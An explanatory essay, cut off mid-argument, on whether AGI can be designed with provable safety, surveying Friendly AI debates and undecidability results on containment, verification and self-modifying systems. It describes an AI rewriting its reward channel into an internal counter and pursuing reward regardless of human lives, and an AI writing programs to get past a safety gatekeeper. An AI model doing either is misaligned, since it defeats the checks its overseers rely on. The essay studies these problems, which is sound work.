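# Can AGI Be Designed with Provable Safety, and How Hard Should One Try Before Calling It Impossible?

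## What a proof of safety is and what it could claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the early 2000s a small group of researchers has argued that nobody should build such a system without a mathematical proof, or something close to one, that it will be safe. Others hold that no such proof can exist for a machine that learns, acts in an open world and may redesign itself, so people will have to rely on probabilistic assurance, meaning confidence based on tests, statistics and judgement. A further claim is that, given the stakes, nobody should call the proof impossible before making a serious attempt at it.

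The dispute developed on mailing lists and forums around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In June 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, put *Creating Friendly AI* online. This book-length document introduced the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI whose goals are, and stay, good for people. Much of the dispute since then has been about the word "proof". It has an exact meaning in mathematics and computer science, but people who argue about whether an AGI could have a proof of safety often have different theorems in mind.

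### A proof about four lines of code

Consider a program that sets the output of one generator in a power station. The generator can safely produce 500 megawatts. A dispatcher requests some number of megawatts, and the program passes the request on unless it is too high:

```
def set_output(requested):
    if requested > 500:
        return 500
    return requested
```

The engineers want the program never to push the generator too far. Before they can prove anything, they have to write a specification, which is a precise statement of what they require. One possible specification is that for every whole number x, `set_output(x)` is at most 500.

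The proof has two cases, since any whole number x is either greater than 500 or at most 500. If x is greater than 500, the program returns 500, which meets the requirement. If x is at most 500, the program skips to its last line and returns x, which also meets the requirement. The requirement therefore holds for every input.

Testing a program on a million requests checks only those requests, while the argument by cases covers every whole number, including the ones nobody would think to try. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification. For larger programs, people write the specification in a formal logic, a tool translates the program into the same logic, and a proof checker (itself a program) checks the argument line by line. Some systems are small enough that a computer can check every case. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*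 (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a fixed tic-tac-toe program as his easy case and says anyone can verify it at the level of its source code. The board has nine squares with three possible states each, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and a computer can check the program's move on every one.

Suppose two of these generators feed the same transmission line, which can carry 800 megawatts. The dispatcher requests 500 megawatts from each. Both programs meet their specification, but the line has to carry 1,000 megawatts, so it overheats and fails. The proof is correct, but whoever wrote the specification considered only the generator and left out the line. A program that always returned 0 would also have met the specification, and the city would have had no power.

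The proof also assumes that x is a whole number. A lot of control software instead uses floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, which include a special value called NaN ("not a number"). NaN can turn up when a faulty sensor leads to a calculation of zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. If the program receives NaN, the test "greater than 500" fails, so the program returns NaN. But "at most 500" is also false of NaN, so the output doesn't meet the requirement. The step "either greater than 500 or at most 500" is therefore an assumption about the inputs, though it looked too obvious to need stating.

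A safety proof also depends on assumptions about hardware. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an entry on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack. Someone might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell. An attacker's program could still change that cell without writing to it, by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side and causing an electromagnetic disturbance. The proof doesn't cover this attack because it assumes ideal transistors.

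A guarantee here is a conclusion proved from stated assumptions. It always has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system meets this requirement". Proofs in pure mathematics also depend on assumptions, so this is not a special weakness of proofs about AI. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI* ("FAI" is short for Friendly AI), allows that a self-improving system's proof of its own stability might hold only if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent.

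A conditional guarantee can still be worth a great deal, because people can often put numbers on the conditions. If a proof shows that n assumptions together imply the requirement, then the requirement can fail only when at least one assumption fails, and so

P(requirement fails) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + … + P(assumption n fails).

Yudkowsky had this kind of accounting in mind. He wanted designers to allow for some probability of error in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and to ensure that a single flipped bit could never destroy the system. His model was *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular machinery, which starts from randomly jostling carbon atoms and arrives at a mechanical logic unit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴. Yudkowsky hoped for something like a 90% probability that what the programmers wrote down matched what they meant. With that figure in the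 inequality, the hardware term hardly matters, because the 10% chance of having proved the wrong thing is so much larger.

### Four claims about one power grid

The example can be scaled up to an AGI that runs a whole country's electricity grid. It decides which plants run, opens and closes circuit breakers, buys fuel, schedules repairs and improves its own software as it learns. Someone who demands a proof that this system is safe could be asking for any of four theorems.

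An outcome claim is a claim that running the system leads to good results in the world. For the grid, it might be that the country's people will be better off with the AGI in charge and that no disaster will follow. Those people would surely want to know this, but as it stands it is hardly a mathematical statement, because it depends on the weather, the fuel market, the reactions of neighbouring governments and how people use cheap electricity, and nobody has axioms for those.

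A design claim is about how the system chooses, namely that it will always pursue a stated goal if its hardware works as assumed. The goal might be to keep every customer supplied with electricity without overloading any equipment. The theorem would then be that the AGI always picks the action that it estimates will best serve this goal. The theorem could still be true if the AGI misjudged a storm and half the country lost power, because the AGI would have been pursuing the same goal with a wrong estimate. If the system rewrites its own software, the claim also has to cover every rewritten version.

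A behaviour claim is that the AGI never takes one precisely defined kind of action, such as sending the command to open the breaker on a hospital's supply line while the hospital's backup generator reports a fault. Of the four claims, this is the closest to the little program above. Engineers might establish it without understanding the AGI at all, by putting a small verified filter between the AGI and the breakers. But the filter does not prevent the same harm by another route. If the AGI overloads a line further upstream, an automatic relay cuts that line off, and the hospital loses power even though nobody sent the forbidden command.

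A risk-bound claim needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment that lets people work out what the system's actions will cause. Call the model M. The claim is then that, under M, the probability of a defined harm stays below a stated number. For the grid, the harm might be a blackout that hits more than a million people for over an hour, and the theorem might be that in any one year

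P_M(blackout) < 1/10,000.

The bound is only as reliable as M. Suppose a city depends on two power lines, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. In a model that treats the failures as independent, the chance of losing both on the same day is one in a million. If nearly every failure comes from a storm that brings down both lines, the true figure is close to one in a thousand. The proved bound would then be too low by a factor of almost a thousand, even though the proof contains no logical error.

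In general, none of these claims implies another. A design claim would get most of the way to good outcomes if the system's goal were really good for people and its beliefs about the world were accurate, but meeting those two conditions is a large part of the difficulty. A risk-bound claim is roughly an outcome claim with "good results" replaced by the absence of a defined harm, and "the world" replaced by a model. A critic who attacks an outcome claim and an advocate who defends a design claim can therefore both be right, and a fair amount of the debate about provable safety seems to have consisted of such exchanges.

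### Proving something about choices

Yudkowsky's essay "Knowability of FAI" aims for a theorem about the search by which an AI finds its actions. His sample theorem is that, if the transistors in a chip behave as they should, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". In his comic version, the AI will always seek, to the best of its knowledge, to get little old ladies to the other side of the street, but the theorem doesn't cover whether they get there. This aim avoids a standing objection to provable Friendliness, which is that it would amount to social science on the scale of a planet, attempted by people who struggle to prove much about ordinary programs.

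In the terms used above, this is a design claim, and it doesn't specify which actions the AGI will take. The grid's operators might not know which of sixty power plants the AGI will start at six in the evening, but still know what purpose it will choose them for.

The hard part is then to define "try to be Friendly" exactly enough for a proof. Yudkowsky asks for the complete criterion by which the AI chooses among actions, including how it learns a model of reality from experience and how it picks out the things in that model that its goal is about. For the grid, the definition would have to specify both the goal "keep every customer supplied" and how the AGI infers from meter readings that there is a household at the end of the wire and that its lights are on. All of this happens inside the chip, so a theorem might be able to cover it. Yudkowsky freely conceded that a proof could not give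 the same assurance about the world outside. Cosmic rays could strike the transistors at exactly the wrong moment and overwrite the program, or Descartes's deceiving demon could have fooled the programmers into thinking there was a computer in front of them.

*Technical definitions of FAI* gives a more compact version of the idea, in which Friendliness, technically defined, would be "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a property that stays true through every step of a process, and a recursively self-improving optimizer is a system that keeps rewriting itself to get better at reaching its goal.

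Yudkowsky's next example has the same problem as the overloaded transmission line, with much more at stake: the theorem is true but helps no one. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, acts to maximise its expected reward. Yudkowsky imagines a buildable, self-improving version with a big green button that delivers reward, and a proof that the system will always "maximize reward channel". The AI might alter its reward channel so that the term refers to an internal counter, which it can increase as it likes. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem holds. If the AI left the button alone, it would use everything it could reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without taking human lives into account.

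He therefore split the work into four problems: finding a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible, designing a system that proves it keeps to a given invariant, working out a reliable procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant, and intending something good. He wanted the AI itself to help turn the intention into an invariant. It would examine the whole causal process that produced it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He was "still trying to figure out" how to do that.

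Richard Loosemore, who posted to the same mailing list, did not accept that the word "proof" belonged here. He compared proving things about an AGI's behaviour to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that AGIs open to formal verification will resemble software more than organisms. Wilson thereby concedes much of the objection, because his answer restricts the project to systems that people design with a proof in mind.

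Some advocates used "provable" in a looser sense. They wanted designers to know what they were doing, and did not require certainty. They would have been delighted with a fifty per cent chance of success if the designers had real grounds for the figure. This view rested on a picture of Friendliness as a very small target, where partial knowledge does not give a proportionate chance of a hit. For example, someone guessing a 150-bit key who knows 100 of the bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about a quadrillion. Learning ten more bits leaves 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, so a guess is still almost certain to fail. If this picture is right, a designer who has a promising heuristic but no account of why it works cannot put the odds of success at 40%, because they may be close to zero.

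Critics replied that "provable" already had a different meaning in programming. They had a point, since an engineer can understand a bridge very well without a theorem about it, and the generator example had a valid theorem even though the line was overlooked. It is also unclear whether good goals are as hard to find as a random key. Still, the looser view gives a decent reason to attempt proofs, even ones that may never succeed, because the attempt forces people to write definitions precise enough for others to find flaws in them.

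The website for the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It disclaims any demand for "mathematical proof that things will go well" and calls such a standard impossible to meet in real life. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier position, even if it sounds like a retreat, because he had already set aside claims about outcomes in "Knowability of FAI".

### Two meanings of "impossible"

People who reject provable safety usually call it impossible, and that word needs the same care as "proof". In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that "impossible" sometimes means that someone has a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms, and sometimes means "I can't see any way to do that." His example of the first is perpetual motion. Because people understand gears, they can show that no collection of gears obeying known physics will achieve it. He admits that whenever he had called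 something impossible himself, he had meant only that he saw no way to do it, and that he had at first ignored Friendly AI altogether for that reason. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* lists "You can't prove an AI correct" among the things that his younger self used to complain were impossible.

A valid impossibility theorem stays valid whatever anyone invents later. The only way around it is to reject one of its axioms or show that it doesn't apply to the problem at hand. A claim of impossibility that means only "I can't see any way" describes what someone knows at the time, so one new idea can overturn it. How much weight such a claim deserves depends on who has looked for a way and for how long.

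An impossibility theorem, like a safety proof, depends on its conditions. Rice's theorem limits what any general method can decide about arbitrary programs, but its conditions may not fit an AGI designed to make a proof possible. An impossibility result about one kind of claim also doesn't necessarily apply to other kinds. Even if someone showed that no theorem could settle how a country will fare with an AGI managing its grid, claims about the filter on the hospital's breaker would be no harder to prove.

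Yampolskiy quotes the distinction between the two usages and tries to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense. He concludes that the problem of controlling AI has no solution and that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is "100% safe". He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that some types of control may be possible in certain situations. So even if his argument succeeds, it leaves room for many claims about behaviour, though he thinks partial safety is not enough where human extinction is possible.

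### The early participants

Five people did much to set the terms of the debate. Yudkowsky held that an AGI should come with a proof that its goal survives its own rewriting. Michael Wilson, an AI developer who shared much of the Singularity Institute's position, wanted a guarantee only that the system's goals stay within certain bounds. Wilson's *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) urged people not to write this off "without trying really hard first". Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director in 2012, granted in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* that Friendly AI looked impossible, but added that problems often do just before a few key insights. Pei Wang, the AGI researcher in that exchange, thought that nobody can design a "safe AI", just as parents cannot ensure that their baby will never become a criminal. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AGI company Novamente, rejected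 the premise that AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end in catastrophe, complaining in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had not found a clear logical argument for it anywhere.

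## Whether mathematics rules out a guarantee

Wang and Goertzel doubted provable safety on informal grounds. Other critics believe that theorems rule it out. Most of these theorems build on one that Alan Turing proved in 1936, about which programs stop and which run forever.

### One checker for every program

The halting problem is the task of working out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone offers a function `halts(p, x)` that always gives the right answer: True if program p stops on input x, and False if it runs forever. Anyone could then write this:

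```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

`halts` gives the wrong answer when `contrary` runs with its own text as the input. If `halts` returns True, `contrary` enters an endless loop, and if `halts` returns False, `contrary` stops at once. So nobody can write a `halts` function that is right every time, even with unlimited time and memory.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried this over to dangerous machines with a program of two lines:

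```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

T can be any program and I any input for it, while `harm_humans()` stands for a specific harmful action that takes a finite time. The first line runs T in isolation, so T can't hurt anyone, and the second line runs only if T stops. The whole program therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I. A checker that could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people could also determine whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

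The command that opens the hospital's breaker could replace `harm_humans()`, so the theorem applies even to claims about behaviour, which require no definition of "harm".

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For the proof, suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, let q be one that lacks it.) Given a program T and an input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result and then behaves exactly like q. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as q and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program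 never outputs anything and lacks it. An algorithm that could check every program for the property could therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem also covers risk-bound claims, because the world model and the program's outputs together determine the probability of a blackout. It would cover an outcome claim too, if anyone could write one down. Design claims are a partial exception because they can refer to how a program is built, and the theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains the breaker command.

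*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a good example of what a universal checker would have to decide. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is only a few lines long, and it is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. The conjecture was still open in 2026, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A universal checker would have to settle it and every other open question of the same form.

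### What remains possible for a single program

None of this affects the proof about `set_output`, the program that caps a generator at 500 megawatts. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the theorem but denied that it makes AI safety impossible. They pointed out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. They compared the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

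Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language contains a harmful operation. They grant that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. But they think such restrictions won't help with superintelligence, because people will program these machines in languages that can express any computation, equip them with powerful sensors and give them the state of the world as input.

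Those reasons are too weak to support the conclusion. Python can express any computation, and `set_output` is a Python program with a two-case proof. Even a universal machine, one that can run any program, can have a provable limit. For example, an interpreter that runs any program from anyone and prints the result will never open a breaker if it has no instruction for doing so. The proof about `halt_harm` itself relies on a limit of this sort, namely that T can't harm anyone while it runs in isolation.

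CSER added that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even a system that outperforms people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to run such subroutines, because those tasks aren't arbitrary. This is plausible, but CSER didn't provide a design for such a system. It also conceded that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

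How much the lack of a universal checker matters depends on who needs the guarantee. A company building one AGI needs a proof only about that system and its later versions, and it can choose a design that makes the proof easier. A regulator who has to judge any system that someone else has trained is much closer to the situation the theorem describes.

Even for a particular program, though, a proof of safety may not be available. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent axiom system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs from such axioms and opens the breaker if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but nobody can prove that from those axioms. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses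 Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave undecidably. The breaker program shows that such cases exist, but no engineer would use it to run a grid, and it doesn't show that a useful AGI has to be one of them.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to illustrate how hard the problem is in practice. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. When their paper was written, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and had been unable to prove that about 40 five-state machines run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

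### Certificates for safe programs

Pérez-Acle also proves that there can be no complete system of proofs, in which every safe program has some proof of its safety. Such a system would be a weaker goal than a universal checker, because it would not require anyone to know how long the search for a proof would take.

In this setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper applies a finite rulebook. Each program it approves must have a certificate, a finite piece of evidence checkable by a fixed procedure in finite time.

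An unsafe program can be certified as unsafe by giving the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden action. The gatekeeper checks this by running the program in isolation for that long. But not every safe program can be certified as safe. Consider the program that runs T on I and opens the breaker if T stops. It is safe exactly when T runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, anyone could solve the halting problem by running T while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, since one of the two would have to succeed. So any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones.

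For two other rules, no rulebook can certify all the violations either. One requires that a program's published output be the same whichever of two secrets it receives, and the other requires that every request eventually get an answer. Suppose the grid's AGI must eventually answer every fault report. However many reports it has answered, it may ignore the next one, and a report that has waited for a month may still get an answer tomorrow.

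Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program, q, that a given rulebook leaves out. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the breaker if it finds one. A sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, can't certify q, because q would then be unsafe. So the search never ends, and q is safe because it never does anything else. Its code consists of the rulebook's checking procedure plus a wrapper of fixed length, so a sound rulebook of n bits always misses a safe program of about n bits.

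The gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting q, since q is useless. The theorem implies that a sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, but it doesn't show how many of them anyone would want to run. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs to see how often the difficulty arises. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running a program for eight steps and approving it if nothing bad had happened missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe programs at the longest length. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and from 128 steps it missed none. Among all 483,641 programs of at most four instructions in a small language, methods that abstain when they lack evidence settled the safety of 98.2% and made no mistakes.

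Simple rules can reject many safe programs. The crudest rule approves a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. Among finite models with exactly three states, this rule approved 71.9% of the safe ones, but among those with five states it approved only 47.3%. An AGI that has to operate breakers would fail such a test.

We also learn little from random programs about an AI that writes programs to get past the gatekeeper. Even against such an AI, a gatekeeper that refuses every program without a valid certificate will never approve one that violates the rule. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that, at best, people must accept a small but positive error rate when they judge whether machines are harmful. That is true if the checker must always answer yes or no. If it may also answer "not proven", the error rate can be zero, but the checker will refuse some safe programs.

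Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its whole job if and only if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no program it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way, admitting only extensions that it can prove safe. For claims about behaviour, the practical question is whether the programs people need fit on such a list, which the theorem leaves open.

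### Finite machines

A common reply to all these results is that real computers are finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs on its own for longer than 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. Somebody could therefore, in principle, watch it for that long and learn whether it ever opens the breaker.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, turn a version of this reply into a design proposal. They agree that no general method can check arbitrary AI systems. They want developers to start from a finite set of components and operations proved to have a desired property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and make sure that the resulting system always halts. An ordinary neural network already halts, since it performs a fixed number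 of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is L bits long, someone could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a "judge function", a program that returns True for acceptable outputs.

An agent built around such a network may lose this property, because it calls the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit to be something like 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and the possible final states to be few enough, perhaps 2⁵, for specialists to examine every one.

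Halting contributes less to the result than the title suggests. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs T for n steps, and opens the breaker if T has stopped by then. It halts on every input but is safe on every input only if T runs forever, so a checker for programs of this kind would solve the halting problem. The method depends on inputs of a fixed size, which Melo and colleagues assume in their example. Even then, a text of 100 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴⁰, and they acknowledge that exhaustive checking is intractable.

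Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to put the judge function inside the system. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a dummy output that the judge accepts. This guarantees that no rejected output ever gets out, the same kind of guarantee that the filter in front of the hospital's breaker provides. It is a behaviour claim, and it holds however strange the network is. They call the result "always aligned", which is true relative to the judge, and say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

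They propose a second way to make a system halt, which is to subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. This is weaker than the counter, which cuts the system off whether or not it acts on its reward. The penalty guarantees a stop only if someone has also proved that the system acts on its reward, and that is a design claim, with all the difficulties of proving one.

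A system that answers questions loses little generality if its running time is limited, but a grid controller has to run for years. It could run in short episodes and restart after each one, but the restarts would form an outer loop, and a guarantee for one episode doesn't automatically cover a thousand of them.

Pérez-Acle also has a result about finite machines. Suppose a checker must always decide correctly whether a program will open the breaker within t steps. One can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, opens the breaker if the checker's answer is no, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within t steps, its answer is wrong. So a checker that is always right must spend roughly t steps on some programs, about as long as it would take to run the program in isolation and watch. For a machine with m bits of memory,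 that can mean around 2ᵐ steps. The result rules out a quick checker that correctly decides every case, but not one that sometimes abstains.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, attacks the finite-machine reply more directly and names Melo and colleagues as a target. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could check one fixed finite system, though in the worst case the search would be hopelessly long, but then asks for a certificate that covers every possible finite hardware configuration, since an AGI that modifies itself might end up on any of them.

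Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and first-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". For any program T, one can write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of T's run as a finite grid. Each row gives the contents of memory at one moment, each later row follows from the one before by T's rules, and in some row T has stopped. A finite structure that fits this description exists exactly when T stops, so "nothing fits this description" is true in every finite structure exactly when T runs forever. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually identify every program that runs forever, which would solve the halting problem.

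The theorem is correct, but it again concerns one procedure for all statements. A particular statement about every finite configuration can have a very short proof. Suppose a controller runs n generators on a line that can carry 800 megawatts, and allows each generator at most 800/n megawatts. The total is then at most n × 800/n = 800, whatever n is. This guarantees the limit for infinitely many hardware configurations without examining them one at a time. Operators could also limit how much hardware the system can use, which would leave a finite number of configurations, though still far too many to search. In practice, it would matter little that some statements about all finite machines can't be proved in any proof system, as long as the statement about the grid isn't one of them.

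Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that change themselves. Let Φ be a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and suppose that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes. Suppose also that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether Φ preserves a program's safety status depends only on what the program computes, and Φ does so for some programs but not others.

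Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certified safety. That doesn't follow. A controller could retrain its demand forecaster every night, while every version has to send its requests through `set_output`, which the retraining cannot alter. The controller would compute something different every day, forever, and no version would ever set the generator above 500 megawatts. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes can escape the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem therefore bears on behaviour claims, and on design claims that must survive rewriting, when nobody has restricted the rewriting.

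Another theorem in the same paper concerns verifiers that observe only finitely many outputs at each stage and approve whatever looks correct. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that behave well in every case the verifier checks and badly in all others. If anything, this is an argument for proofs that work from the code, like the one about `set_output`.

### A safe system with a blind spot

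Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under unusual definitions of those three terms. Their system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains with "don't know". It is safe if it never gives a wrong answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has a non-zero probability of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, so a single such problem that it can never solve disqualifies it.

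Let A be such a system, and suppose that it judges whether programs stop. In the simplest case A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. The problem that defeats it is this program:

```
def defy():
    if A(defy) == "stops":
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

If A answers "stops", `defy` runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers "runs forever", `defy` stops and A is wrong. To be safe, A must therefore abstain, in which case `defy` goes straight to its last line and stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and so has a short proof that `defy` stops, but A can never give that answer. By their definition, A is not an AGI.

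Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to finding routes through networks. They also show that it holds with a time limit of t steps: some program has a short proof that it won't stop within the limit, yet A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly t steps. A similar result holds when they replace strict safety with a looser standard, which requires only that the probabilities A gives be within 0.25 of the true ones. If A always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, yet A always abstains on it.

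The proof works because people are allowed to use the premise "A is safe" and A is not. A can write out the same argument and conclude that *if* A is safe, then `defy` stops, but it can't prove that `defy` stops without that assumption. Löb's theorem, which limits what a consistent system can prove about its own reliability, is the general form of this obstacle.

People have the same limitation. Suppose a program telephones a mathematician named Anna, asks her whether it will stop, and loops forever if she says yes. Anna can't truthfully say yes, but a colleague in the next room can see that the program will stop as soon as she hangs up without saying it. Few people would conclude that Anna lacks general intelligence. A second AI that trusted A could solve `defy` as the colleague does, although a similar program would defeat the two systems combined. Panigrahy and Sharan make a similar point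 about retraining A to handle `defy`, since a new program would defeat the retrained system.

This theorem doesn't rule out proving a system safe. It assumes a behaviour claim, that A never gives a wrong answer, and derives a limit on which problems A can solve. The same limit would apply if people trusted A because of tests and statistics, so the theorem is no reason to prefer those to a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs that query a general-purpose system about themselves may not be far-fetched. A grid AGI might well have to review software that calls the AGI. For most such software, it could answer "don't know" and leave the decision to someone else. The limit would be a bigger problem for an AGI that has to approve its own successor.

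### Powerful systems that mathematics cannot find

The results so far are about safety or correctness. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved a result about power. He considers programs that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones from the digits so far. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most n, so a larger n means a more powerful predictor.

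For any predictor p there is a sequence that it always gets wrong, namely the one whose next digit is always the opposite of p's prediction. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping each answer, so the sequence is only slightly more complex than p. It follows that a predictor in Pₙ can't be much simpler than n itself: for some constant c,

K(p) > n − c for every p in Pₙ.

Legg then shows that we cannot prove which predictors are the most powerful. For any consistent axiom system that can express statements of the form "p is in Pₙ", one can write a program that takes a given n, searches the system's proofs until it finds one of such a statement, and outputs p. This program is short, because it needs only a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or some 20 bits if n is a million. If the search succeeded, the complexity of p would be little more than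 the length of the program. But every member of Pₙ has a complexity of about n or more, which is a contradiction for large n, so the search never succeeds. Beyond some threshold, infinitely many statements of this form are true, but the system can prove none of them. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer.

Whether this matters depends on the sequences that make prediction so hard. Legg proves that if some program can produce the nth digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point, then one short predictor learns it, along with every other sequence of that kind. The difficult sequences are therefore those that exceed this limit again and again. At the hundredth digit the limit is already about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Electricity demand and wind speeds are probably not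 like that. An AGI could be extremely useful without belonging to Pₙ for any large n, so the loss of generality looks harmless. (The short predictor is itself far too slow to use, so this doesn't make real forecasting easy.)

Legg also drew a softer conclusion, which has turned out to describe practice better. He argued that powerful predictors are complicated and complicated algorithms are hard to analyse, so at some point their development has to become mainly experimental. Developers did find today's large neural networks by experiment. That makes it hard to prove things about the networks' inner workings, for reasons that have little to do with Gödel.

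Around the same time, Legg thought he could go further and prove that nobody can prove AI Friendly. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists his post under the title "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to the blog Nintil, Legg had a proof sketch that in the end "wasn't solid". A 2016 commenter there, jsevillamol, reconstructed the main idea as being that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, and that no such proof can exist, for reasons like those in Legg's theorem.

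The same reader noticed that this overlooks proofs that assume the AI is powerful and establish only that, if so, it is safe. Many claims about behaviour don't need that assumption. For example, the cap in `set_output` holds whether the request comes from a dispatcher or from a forecaster whose abilities nobody can ever prove.

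## Whether a guarantee can hold for a system that learns and rewrites itself

A cap on a generator's output can stay in place while everything around it changes, but it is harder to see what would keep a goal fixed in a system that keeps learning. Self-modification, in which a system changes its own program or goals or builds its successor, adds to the difficulty. Wang thought that learning alone made guaranteed safety impossible.

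### Goals that change with experience

In Muehlhauser and Wang's exchange of 2012, Wang started from his own definition of intelligence, which is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI never has all the knowledge or computing time it needs, so it has to keep revising its beliefs in the light of experience.
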